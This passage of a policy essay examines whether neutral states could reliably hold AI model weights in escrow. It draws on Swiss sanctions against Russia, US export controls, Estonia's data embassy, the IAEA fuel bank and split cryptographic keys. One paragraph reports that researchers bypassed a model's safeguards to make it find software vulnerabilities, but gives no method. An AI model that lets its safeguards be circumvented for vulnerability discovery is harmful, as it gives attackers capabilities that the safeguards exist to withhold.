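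The consequences for the hosts also differed. Switzerland lost the mandate to represent Ukraine in Moscow and, for a time, its appeal as a venue. The UAE gained Russian money and most of the peace talks, but its banks came under closer American scrutiny. The Moscow Times' *Russia and Ukraine Hold New Round of U.S.-Mediated Peace Talks* (2026) describes low expectations for the November round, so the talks may have been worth less than the money.

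## How sanctions would reach AI weights held in a neutral state

Russians kept money in Geneva and Dubai because it was useful or safe there. A state that had agreed not to develop the most capable AI models itself might want model weights held abroad for a different reason, to guarantee that it could keep using someone else's models.

### The case for putting weights in escrow

A few countries, mainly the United States and China, develop most advanced AI, and other governments depend on what companies there choose to sell them. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, examine how leading states could share AI systems, the resources needed to build them or the profits. One motive they discuss is to bargain with other countries by offering access to those that comply with international safety rules. They warn that a powerful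 state could use the same offer to coerce weaker ones.

Access works as a reward for compliance only if the provider can withdraw it. But a country that has given up its own AI programme has nothing to fall back on, so it will want access that nobody can withdraw. A possible compromise is escrow, in which a third party would hold a copy of the weights and release it to the country if the provider cut off access while the country was keeping its side of the agreement. The provider could still punish a breach, but it could not decide alone whether a breach had occurred.

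In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) approach the problem from the provider's side, asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Public promises may not be enough, because governments change and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking his word to an adversary. They therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. A copy of the weights already held abroad would come closer to such a guarantee than a promise of continued service would. Patell and Guest include escrow among their options, but in a group they call particularly speculative.

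No published proposal appears to name Switzerland as custodian of a state's model weights, so there is no draft treaty or contract to examine. The rules Switzerland applied to Russia are the best available guide to how sanctions would affect such weights.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a government quickly cut off users' access to an American AI model. On 9 June the San Francisco AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

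At 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received a government order to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the order came from the Commerce Department, and a US official confirmed this. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

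The department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) maintains that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the discovery as far more dangerous than Anthropic did. The dispute was between Anthropic and the US government, and the foreign customers had done nothing to cause it.

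The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Users got Fable 5 back the next day, after 19 days without it. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, and that OpenAI, a rival company, limited the release of its own new model under pressure from the administration. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

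A competing Japanese laboratory advertised its model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to an article in Lawfare, which argues that the loss of trust abroad will be hard to repair. Christakis (2026) replies in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the intention, since American customers lost the models too, but a foreign ministry that relied on Fable 5 would still have lost it that Friday evening. The episode is good evidence that access can end without notice, but weaker evidence of what a hostile government would do, because this interruption was short and the older models kept working.

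### A deposit in Zurich

Suppose a large state agrees not to train frontier models. In return, an American company gives the state's ministries access to its best model and deposits a copy of the weights with a custodian in Zurich. If the access stops for 14 days, the custodian must give the state's ministry of science a copy. Two years later the state invades a country on the EU's border. The next day the company cuts off access on Washington's orders. The EU also adopts sanctions. Fifteen days after the invasion, the ministry is entitled to its copy and asks for it.

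If events followed the 2022 timetable, the ministry would be too late. Switzerland froze the assets of listed Russians four days after the invasion of Ukraine and banned transactions with the Russian central bank after eight. The contract could set a shorter waiting period, but if access were cut off a day after the invasion, the period would have to be under three days to release the weights before the freeze. A waiting period that short would also have released the weights in June 2026, over a dispute about one company's safeguards, so drafters would have to risk an accidental release to avoid one that comes too late.

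The deeper difficulty is that the same invasion leads the United States to cut off access, which is when the depositor needs the weights, and leads Switzerland to adopt sanctions. A Swiss escrow would be more useful in a case like the Fable suspension, where the Swiss government would have no reason of its own to stop the release.

The Embargo Act would let Switzerland adopt EU sanctions against the state even without a war, for example if the state were in a dispute with the EU over human rights. The law of neutrality would not apply in that case.

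### The asset freeze

The precedent is the freeze of 28 February 2022, which the Ukraine Ordinance continued. It covers intangible property, so a file of weights falls within its wording. Whether this file is frozen depends on who owns it. If the American company kept ownership and gave the state only a right to a copy, the file in the vault would not be the state's property. That would not help the ministry, because the ordinance also prohibits making anything of value available to a listed person or body, whoever owns it.

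This assumes that the ministry is on the sanctions list. In 2022 Switzerland froze the assets of Putin and his prime minister but covered the central bank's reserves with a separate ban, which suggests that it did not treat all Russian state property as belonging to the two men. A science ministry might be left out of the first round of listings. The Swiss government could then copy a later EU listing or write a separate ban, as it did for the reserves.

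SECO can make an exception to allow someone to carry out an existing contract with a listed party, such as the escrow agreement. But it would probably not allow the release of a frontier model to a government at war with a country that Switzerland's neighbours were arming.

### Technology, services and payments

The 2022 ordinance's bans on exporting dual-use and other strategically useful goods to Russia depend on the destination country, so similar bans would apply even to a ministry that was not itself on a sanctions list. But such bans cover only items on the control lists, and a general-purpose language model is not obviously one of them. A model trained to design missiles would be easier to classify as controlled technology.

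The government has since extended these rules to some intellectual property and software, and it would probably add model weights once the question arose. Until then, an unlisted ministry whose release condition was already met might be able to receive its file lawfully. A short gap would be enough, because the custodian could send a two-terabyte file over a 10-gigabit connection in under half an hour.

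If Switzerland treated weights as militarily relevant, its duty of equal treatment as a neutral state could require it to withhold the invaded country's weights as well as the invader's, just as it restricted exports of certain military goods to Ukraine. Switzerland kept those restrictions until August 2026, so the invaded country could wait years for its copy.

The ordinance's bans on services are narrower because they cover only services connected with controlled goods. They would not apply to the file itself, but if the weights counted as controlled, they would stop the custodian from decrypting, installing or repairing the model for the ministry. They would matter most if the custodian kept the weights in Zurich and ran the model there for the state, because the Swiss government could end that continuous service as abruptly as the American government ended access to Fable 5.

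Payment rules would apply to the custodian's fees. A state facing measures like those of March 2022 on the Russian central bank and SWIFT could struggle to pay for storage, and if it had paid years in advance, Switzerland might freeze the unspent money. The ordinance allows payments necessary for data-centre services in Switzerland, an exception that might cover storage. If so, the custodian could legally keep charging the state while being barred from handing over the weights.

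### Export rules in the developer's country

Even a willing Swiss government could not guarantee the release by itself, because American export rules can still apply to American technology abroad. If a custodian in Zurich sends such technology to a third country, the United States regards this as a re-export and may require a licence. Switzerland used the same kind of power in 2022, when it refused to let Denmark give Ukraine Swiss-made armoured vehicles that had left Switzerland long before.

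The US control list has no entry for model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, would have added one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, never enforced it, and formally withdrew it in November 2026, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports. An American company could therefore probably send weights to a Swiss custodian today without a licence.

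The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a particular model in an afternoon. It stopped access to Fable 5 with an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that a certain transaction now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department had often used such letters for chip sales to China, but never so broadly. When the department eased the order on 26 June, the commerce secretary wrote that certain organisations no longer needed a licence "to export, reexport, or in-country transfer" Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026). The wording implies that the original restriction covered re-exports. A similar letter to the custodian in Zurich could make handing over the weights a breach of American law.

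Lawyers have questioned whether the department had the power to block ordinary users. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends a question to a model never sees its weights or code, and that the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The letter cited a provision on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners of every nationality. In a lawsuit filed on 23 June, one company argued that using a model over the internet is not an export.

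These objections would not help the ministry of science, because handing over the file transfers the technology itself. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls, and Harvard Law Review likewise says that access to them is probably a release of technology. The American government would therefore have a stronger case against the Zurich custodian than it had against Fable 5's users.

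A Swiss court might not enforce an American licence requirement, but the custodian would still need American chips and a bank with access to dollars. That dependence could lead it to comply without a court order, as Turkish banks did when they gave up Russian payment cards in 2022.

European rules are less specific. The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 treats sending software or technology electronically as an export, but its control list, as updated in 2025, has no separate entry for model weights. A member state can still require a licence for an unlisted item if it tells the exporter that the item may be for military use in a country under an arms embargo. If the developer were French or German, its government could use this power before the weights left for Zurich. EU sanctions also bind EU citizens wherever they work. A German engineer employed by the Swiss custodian could commit an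 offence under German law by helping with the release, even if Switzerland had not yet adopted the relevant sanction.

### Copying, recall and chips

Weights differ from gold and securities in ways that affect both the host's decision and what the depositor gets out of it. For example, the custodian can release a copy and still have the file, so it can serve several depositors from one vault, and a freeze on one of them takes nothing from the others. But the host can also break its promise to keep others out and still keep its promise to return the weights. If it lets an ally copy them, it can still give the depositor a perfect copy years later, whereas it cannot return gold it has confiscated.

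Nobody can recall the weights once the depositor has them, even if the depositor is a government that turns out to be preparing an attack. A bank that freezes too much can correct the mistake, as Swiss banks did in the spring of 2022. A cautious host therefore has a strong reason to refuse to release the weights whenever the facts are in doubt.

It also makes partial exemptions hard to grant. SECO could release frozen money for food and fertiliser because it could tie the payment to a particular purchase. The imagined state might sincerely ask for the weights to keep its hospitals running, but its army could use the same file. If the host ran the model for the hospitals instead, the state would again depend on a service that others can switch off.

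The depositor also needs chips to run the model. If it has too few, it gains little even if the custodian fully keeps its promise. The bans of 2022 would stop the depositor from buying controlled chips in Switzerland, and American rules would make them hard to get elsewhere. A depositor that foresaw this could stockpile chips, though they would age too.

Running the model in a Swiss data centre became harder in November 2026 under a rule on remote access to advanced chips from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control agency. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold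 at about 750 Nvidia H100 chips and names China, Russia and Iran among the countries. That is probably enough computing power to run a large model for one ministry, but far too little for a big country's whole administration.

The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre has already installed, if it later starts serving such a customer. Its text refers to companies, so it might not cover a ministry, but it would cover a state-owned company running the model for the ministry. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules. A state that had relied on that advice when signing an escrow agreement would have lost part of what it bargained for.

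Moving the deposit to Singapore would not avoid the problem either. Under the same rule, most buyers there now need a licence for advanced chips, except companies based in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

### How quickly an escrowed copy ages

AI weights frozen in Switzerland for four years would, unlike gold, lose much of their value because better models would replace them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a closed model deposited on the day of its release will be no better than a free download after about four months.

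In the Zurich case, the copy was two years old when the state invaded its neighbour. By then the state could have downloaded an open model 20 months more advanced than the copy, without asking the custodian, the Swiss government or the company. If it challenged the freeze and waited as long as the Russian billionaire's half-brother did for SECO's first decision, it would wait another 34 months. Delay therefore does lasting damage to the depositor, even if the host can regard its refusal as temporary.

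The four-month figure reflects conditions in which companies are free to build and publish stronger models. An agreement by states to give up frontier AI might slow progress or restrict open releases, and an escrowed copy would then keep its value for longer. The copy would also be worth more if open models lagged further behind in the abilities the depositor cared about, or if their makers stopped publishing them. Even an outdated model can translate documents and write software, so the copy would guarantee the depositor at least a minimum level of capability.

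To guarantee more, the company would have to deposit each new model as it came out. Each deposit would be a new export, which the American government could stop with another letter. The state could keep its right to the copies already in Zurich, but within a few months of the last delivery they might be so outdated that it had little reason to claim them.

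## Ways to make a neutral host's promise more credible

When a depositor asks for its property in the middle of a crisis, the host state has to disappoint either the depositor or its own partners. It will probably keep its promise if breaking it would cost more. A broken promise can cost the host future custody business (L), a bond it has put up as security (F) and damages (D). Keeping the promise costs whatever the host's partners impose in response (P). The promise is therefore credible when

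L + F + D > P

In 2022, Switzerland stood to lose little by breaking its promise. Assuming Swiss banks earn 1 per cent a year on the wealth they manage, the CHF 7.5 billion frozen as of November 2022 brought them about CHF 75 million a year. Losing every Russian client, whose assets bankers roughly estimated at CHF 150–200 billion, would have cost them CHF 1.5–2 billion a year. Switzerland had put up no bond, and it had little reason to fear damages because its own courts accepted the Embargo Act as a sufficient legal basis for the freeze.

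Nobody can estimate P, because Switzerland joined the sanctions before its partners had penalised it. American pressure on Turkish banks and on Raiffeisen suggests that a penalty could have included restricted access to the dollar, which would probably have cost Switzerland far more than CHF 2 billion. Many Swiss people also wanted the sanctions, so a government that left the accounts open would have faced opposition at home.

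A large custody business raises L, but it also gives a host's partners more ways to hurt it, because the host builds that business by connecting its banks to foreign markets. A larger business therefore does not necessarily make the host more reliable. Model weights would also bring in much less money than private wealth, since only a few states would deposit them, so a host that stores weights would need some other reason to keep its promise.

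### Bonds and hostages

Patell and Guest discuss escrow as a bond for good conduct. The United States would hand money, assets or computing power to a third party, and would get them back only if it kept its promise not to threaten its rivals. A state that stores weights in Zurich wants a guarantee that the host will give it access. The host could therefore post a bond too, which it would lose if it refused a valid request. Versions of the three difficulties that Patell and Guest identify would then arise.

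One difficulty with a deposit is deciding when to return it. If the United States gets its deposit back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that the owner can use while it stays in escrow, such as AI chips abroad that American companies operate remotely. Alternatively, the custodian could return the deposit some time after American AI reached an agreed level, which would give adversaries a limited period of safety. A host would have to leave its bond in place for as long as it held the weights, so the bond would need a similar design. Interest-bearing securities might work, with the interest going to the host.

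The amount is also hard to set. A very large bond is politically unrealistic, a small one deters nobody, and economic growth from AI could make a sum that is large today trivial. Patell and Guest tentatively suggest increasing the deposit over time, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. For a host, the bond would have to cover the gap between P and whatever else the host would lose by refusing. Once the host's partners know the size of the bond, they can widen that gap by threatening more or by offering to compensate the host for losing it.

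The last difficulty is that a country with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force. The custodian could threaten to destroy the deposit at the first sign of an attack, which would force the aggressor to strike two targets at once. That works when the deposit is held as a hostage, but destroying the weights would deprive the depositor of what it wanted.

A host's bond also needs a custodian. A depositor who held the bond might never return it. If a third state held it, the depositor would have to trust that state to pay out in a crisis. Switzerland would naturally have posted a bond in dollars or euros, and in March 2022 the authorities that controlled those currencies would have been very unlikely to pay it to Russia.

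*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) describes a related way to penalise leaving an agreement. Two states would jointly guard and monitor a data centre in a neutral country, and in normal operation nothing would enter or leave without the consent of both. Each could move some of its AI chips there and would lose them if it broke the agreement. They could start with a few chips and, as trust grew, add more in step with each other.

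Joint guards would make it harder for a Swiss custodian to let an ally copy the weights secretly. They would do less to ensure that the weights were released, since the developer's government would have a say over what left the building. Harack and colleagues concede that a host can always seize such a site by force, and add that the site's security problems have no publicly known robust solution. If Switzerland adopted sanctions against the depositor's country, as it did against Russia in 2022, it might not need force, because it could refuse entry to the depositor's staff and equipment.

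### A treaty that keeps the host out

In 2017 Estonia arranged to keep backups of important government data in Luxembourg, at a site commonly known as a data embassy, in case an attack destroyed its servers at home. The agreement appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017), the bill the government put before parliament. No Luxembourg official may enter the rooms without Estonia's consent, which Luxembourg may presume only in a fire or similar emergency. Nobody in Luxembourg may search or seize the data, and the authorities may not restrict the site's communications. Three arbitrators settle any dispute the two countries cannot resolve themselves.

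A treaty like this would make the legal consequences of a refusal more serious, and the host's ministers could cite it when partners pressed them. Either side must give 24 months' notice to end it, whereas Switzerland changed its policy on Russian accounts in four days.

The agreement would also make it hard for an occupier to get the data with a forced signature, the kind of trick Germany used to get Czechoslovak gold in 1939. If Luxembourg cannot identify Estonia's authorised representative, it must protect the data as it protects its own archives and hand them only to a legal representative of the Estonian state.

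The memorandum attached to the bill explains that the site is not legally an embassy and that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations does not apply to it. Siim Sikkut, then Estonia's chief information officer, therefore overstated the protection when he described the site to Euronews (2019) as "our territory, our jurisdiction". The difference could matter in a crisis. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility (2001), a state that retaliates against another's unlawful act must still respect the other state's diplomatic premises and archives, but a host could argue that a data centre does not qualify.

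Estonia wanted a treaty because it did not trust the Vienna Convention to cover servers. In Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, the Estonian lawyer Laura Kask explains that her country did not want to be the first to test the question in court. The article also quotes law professor Ian Walden, who calls the enforceability of the Convention's rules "somewhat doubtful". A special treaty makes clear what the host has promised, but the depositor still has to get the host to comply.

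Estonia and Luxembourg have never been in that position, as both belong to the EU and NATO. The Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* describes the idea as storing data in a "friendly country", and Monaco, which opened a site there in 2021, is also on friendly terms with Luxembourg. International and EU law govern the Estonian agreement, so arbitrators might have to consider any EU sanctions against the depositor. A neutral host outside the EU could leave out the clause that applies EU law, but its neighbours might then object to the whole agreement.

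Inviolability also suits backups better than escrow. Estonia can enter its rooms in Luxembourg and copy its data whenever it likes, so Luxembourg would have to break the treaty to stop it. A state with weights in escrow must not be able to access them until the release condition is met. Even then, it would depend on the custodian to release them, so the treaty would have to exempt the custodian from the host's sanctions law.

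### An international body as custodian

A country that does not enrich its own uranium has much the same problem as one that gives up frontier AI, since foreign suppliers could cut it off for political reasons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and inspects civilian nuclear power, keeps a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for such countries at a metallurgical plant in eastern Kazakhstan. The IAEA says this is enough to power a large city for three years.

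Kazakhstan's host agreement with the IAEA is part of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement between the Government of the Republic* (2016). The IAEA owns the uranium and pays one euro a year to store it. Kazakhstan may not confiscate it or interfere with it in any other way, even by passing a law, and must not obstruct its movement. If Kazakhstan breaks the agreement and the IAEA has to move the uranium abroad, Kazakhstan pays for the move. The agreement renews automatically every ten years unless either side gives a year's notice.

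The IAEA's director general, not Kazakhstan, therefore decides who gets the fuel, using criteria approved by the agency's Board of Governors. The applicant must have lost its supply in exceptional circumstances and have no other source. The agency's latest inspection findings must show no diversion of nuclear material, and the Board must not be considering any problem with inspections in that country. The applicant must also pay the full cost of restocking. A state could thus lose its claim before anyone had proved a violation if its rivals had brought its nuclear record before the Board.

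Deciding why a supply has stopped is also difficult. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) doubted that the IAEA's director general could do so, because the agency does not know the terms of commercial fuel contracts. An AI custodian would have had similar trouble judging whether the suspension of Fable 5 was justified. The custodian could avoid the question by releasing the weights after any interruption of a fixed length, but it would then have to release them even if the depositor's own violation caused the interruption.

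The uranium must also get out of Kazakhstan, which is landlocked, so the IAEA negotiated transit agreements with Russia and China and transport contracts with a Kazakh company and Russia's TENEX. World Nuclear News' *IAEA and Russia agree on transit for LEU Bank* reports that TENEX handles all the logistics on Russian territory. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation* reports that, after the first delivery in 2019, an official said she was confident the route would work if a country requested fuel. A country at odds with both Russia and China might be less confident. Model weights are easier to move because an encrypted file can travel over any network, but a courier carrying drives out of Switzerland would have to cross EU territory or airspace.

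The reserve still held 90 tonnes in May 2026, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, so it seems no state has drawn on it. The IAEA has not yet had to release fuel against the wishes of a powerful member. The United States gave about $50 million and the EU about $32 million of the $150 million that pays for the reserve's first 20 years. Such donors would have influence over a director general who later needed more money. The Bank for International Settlements also had strong immunities, and it suspended the Russian central bank without waiting for a Swiss order.

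Kazakhstan may soon hold more sensitive material. RFE/RL's *Iran's Uranium Stockpile May Put Kazakhstan At The Center* names it as a possible custodian of Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Financial Times in May 2026 that Kazakhstan was open to the idea and that both Iran and the United States might accept it, according to the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk. Rivals can therefore find the same host acceptable even during a conflict. But this deposit would mainly serve to keep the uranium away from Iran, and Washington would not object if Kazakhstan refused to return it.

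### Hosts in rival blocs and divided keys

The Kazakh reserve is one of several. Russia set aside its own 120-tonne reserve for IAEA members in 2010, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The United States and Britain have similar programmes, which an American official quoted by Exchange Monitor described as complementing the one in Kazakhstan. A country in a dispute with Russia, such as Ukraine, can turn to the United States instead. Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* still listed Ukraine as a member of a Russian-hosted uranium enrichment centre after Russia had annexed Crimea.

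This works for uranium because each bloc can stock its own fuel and the fuel is much the same. An American company's weights exist only where that company has allowed a copy, and the US government would be unlikely to allow one in a country close to China. It would be more realistic to deposit an American model in one host country and a Chinese model in another. If the depositor fell out with one bloc, it could still claim the other bloc's model, though its ministries would have to adapt their systems to that model.

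Having several hosts also reduces each one's power over the depositor. Harack and colleagues make this point about neutral data centres, which a single host could threaten to shut down to extract concessions.

The developer could instead give the depositor an encrypted copy of the weights at the start and divide the key among the hosts. In a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each of three hosts receives a different point on the line. Any two hosts can draw the line and find the key, but one host alone cannot, because countless lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one point reveals nothing about the key.

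Each host would then have to send only a few bytes, and no bank or data centre would need to hold the weights. Sanctions could still forbid sending those bytes. Division also creates new targets, because a depositor with capable hackers would need to steal only two short numbers to unlock a file it already had.

Harack and colleagues discuss the same technique for licences to run AI chips, and warn that requiring all the key holders to agree gives each one a veto. A depositor would therefore want to require agreement from as few hosts as possible, while the developer would want to require it from more.

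### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that each of three hosts would honour a valid request with probability 0.7. The figure is invented. If any one host can release the weights, and the hosts decide independently, the depositor fails only if all three refuse. Its chance of access is

1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

If two of the three must agree, its chance is the probability that exactly two release plus the probability that all three do:

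3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 78.4%

Each host might also release the weights wrongly, through theft, bribery or a mistake. If the chance of this is 2 per cent per host, the risk of a wrongful release is 5.9 per cent (1 − 0.98³) when any one of the three hosts can release the weights, and 0.12 per cent (3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³) when two must agree.

| Rule | Access, independent hosts | Access, hosts acting together | Wrongful release, independent errors |
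|---|---|---|---|
| Any one host releases | 97.3% | 70% | 5.9% |
| Two of three must agree | 78.4% | 70% | 0.12% |

With independent hosts, the two-of-three rule makes a wrongful release about 50 times less likely but reduces the depositor's chance of access by 19 percentage points. A developer worried about theft would insist on this rule, while a depositor would prefer the less strict one.

If all three hosts release or all three refuse, extra hosts do not improve access, which stays at 70 per cent under either rule, as the column for hosts acting together shows. Their mistakes could still be independent, since a theft in one country does not cause a theft in another. The one-host rule would then carry a higher risk of a leak without giving better access. If the hosts are likely to act together, the parties should choose the two-of-three rule, because it would barely reduce the depositor's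 access.

Hosts are independent if one host's refusal doesn't make another's more likely. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland, Austria, Ireland and Singapore all acted against Russian money within about ten days. All but Singapore did so by following the same EU decisions. American threats later made even Emirati and Turkish banks more cautious. A single letter from the US Commerce Department could likewise apply to custodians of an American model in all three host countries.

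A modest amount of independence helps only a little. If the hosts acted together in eight crises out of ten and independently in the other two, access under the one-host rule would be 75.5 per cent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 97.3). The average also doesn't show which crises the hosts would refuse in. They might release the weights in every minor dispute but refuse in every war, when access matters most to the depositor.

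The best argument for choosing hosts from rival blocs is that they should be less likely to refuse a depositor at the same time. But a depositor that has quarrelled with one bloc would then rely on the other, and the two-of-three rule requires two hosts to agree. If two of the hosts belonged to the hostile bloc, the friendly host's agreement would not be enough.

### A copy the depositor already has

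Estonia's data embassy is less risky than it looks because it holds backups. e-Estonia (2020) lists ten datasets that Estonia planned to copy to Luxembourg, including the land register, the population register and the courts' filing system. Estonia runs the originals at home, so Luxembourg could do serious harm by refusing access only if Estonia had also lost the originals.

A state that already had a usable copy of the weights would be equally safe from its host, and would hardly need a host at all. But the developer's government could then no longer enforce the agreement by cutting off the state's access.

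The developer could limit the loss by supplying the model on sealed chips that stop working unless their licence is regularly renewed. Harack and colleagues point out that who controls such licences largely determines who can leave an agreement without losing too much. A state that has the chips and controls the licences can leave and keep using the chips, but if the other side controls the licences, the chips may become useless, so the depositor would have gained little over the remote service it started with.

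The developer could instead hand over an older model outright and put only the newest in escrow. The developer would lose little by this, because open models are so close behind the best ones. But for the same reason, the depositor could download something similar for free, unless the developer had adapted the older model to the depositor's needs.

### When the Security Council decides

A binding decision of the UN Security Council would defeat almost all of these arrangements. Article 25 of the UN Charter requires members to carry out the Council's decisions, and Article 103 gives their Charter obligations priority over any other treaty. A host that had signed an agreement like Luxembourg's would have to set it aside if the Council ordered a freeze. The host would probably owe no damages and could argue for keeping its bond.

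The Council can also order states to do more than freeze assets. In May 2003 it adopted Resolution 1483, which required states to transfer the frozen funds of Iraq's former government to a development fund for the country. Switzerland issued an ordinance the following year to confiscate such assets and transfer them to the fund. Switzerland had no comparable power over lawfully acquired Russian assets, on which the Council was deadlocked.

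An international custodian would offer little protection, because a Security Council decision would still bind the country where the weights were and any country they had to cross. Using hosts in rival blocs would offer little protection either, because the United States, Russia and China can each veto such a decision. If it passed, the great powers on which those hosts relied would have supported it or let it pass. The hosts would then probably all refuse, and the holders of a divided key would be under the same obligation. The parties could ask the Council to endorse the escrow agreement in advance, but a later resolution could override that endorsement.

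A depositor that already had the weights could keep running them on the chips it owned. Otherwise it would need a veto or an ally willing to use one, and most states that might rely on escrow have no veto of their own.
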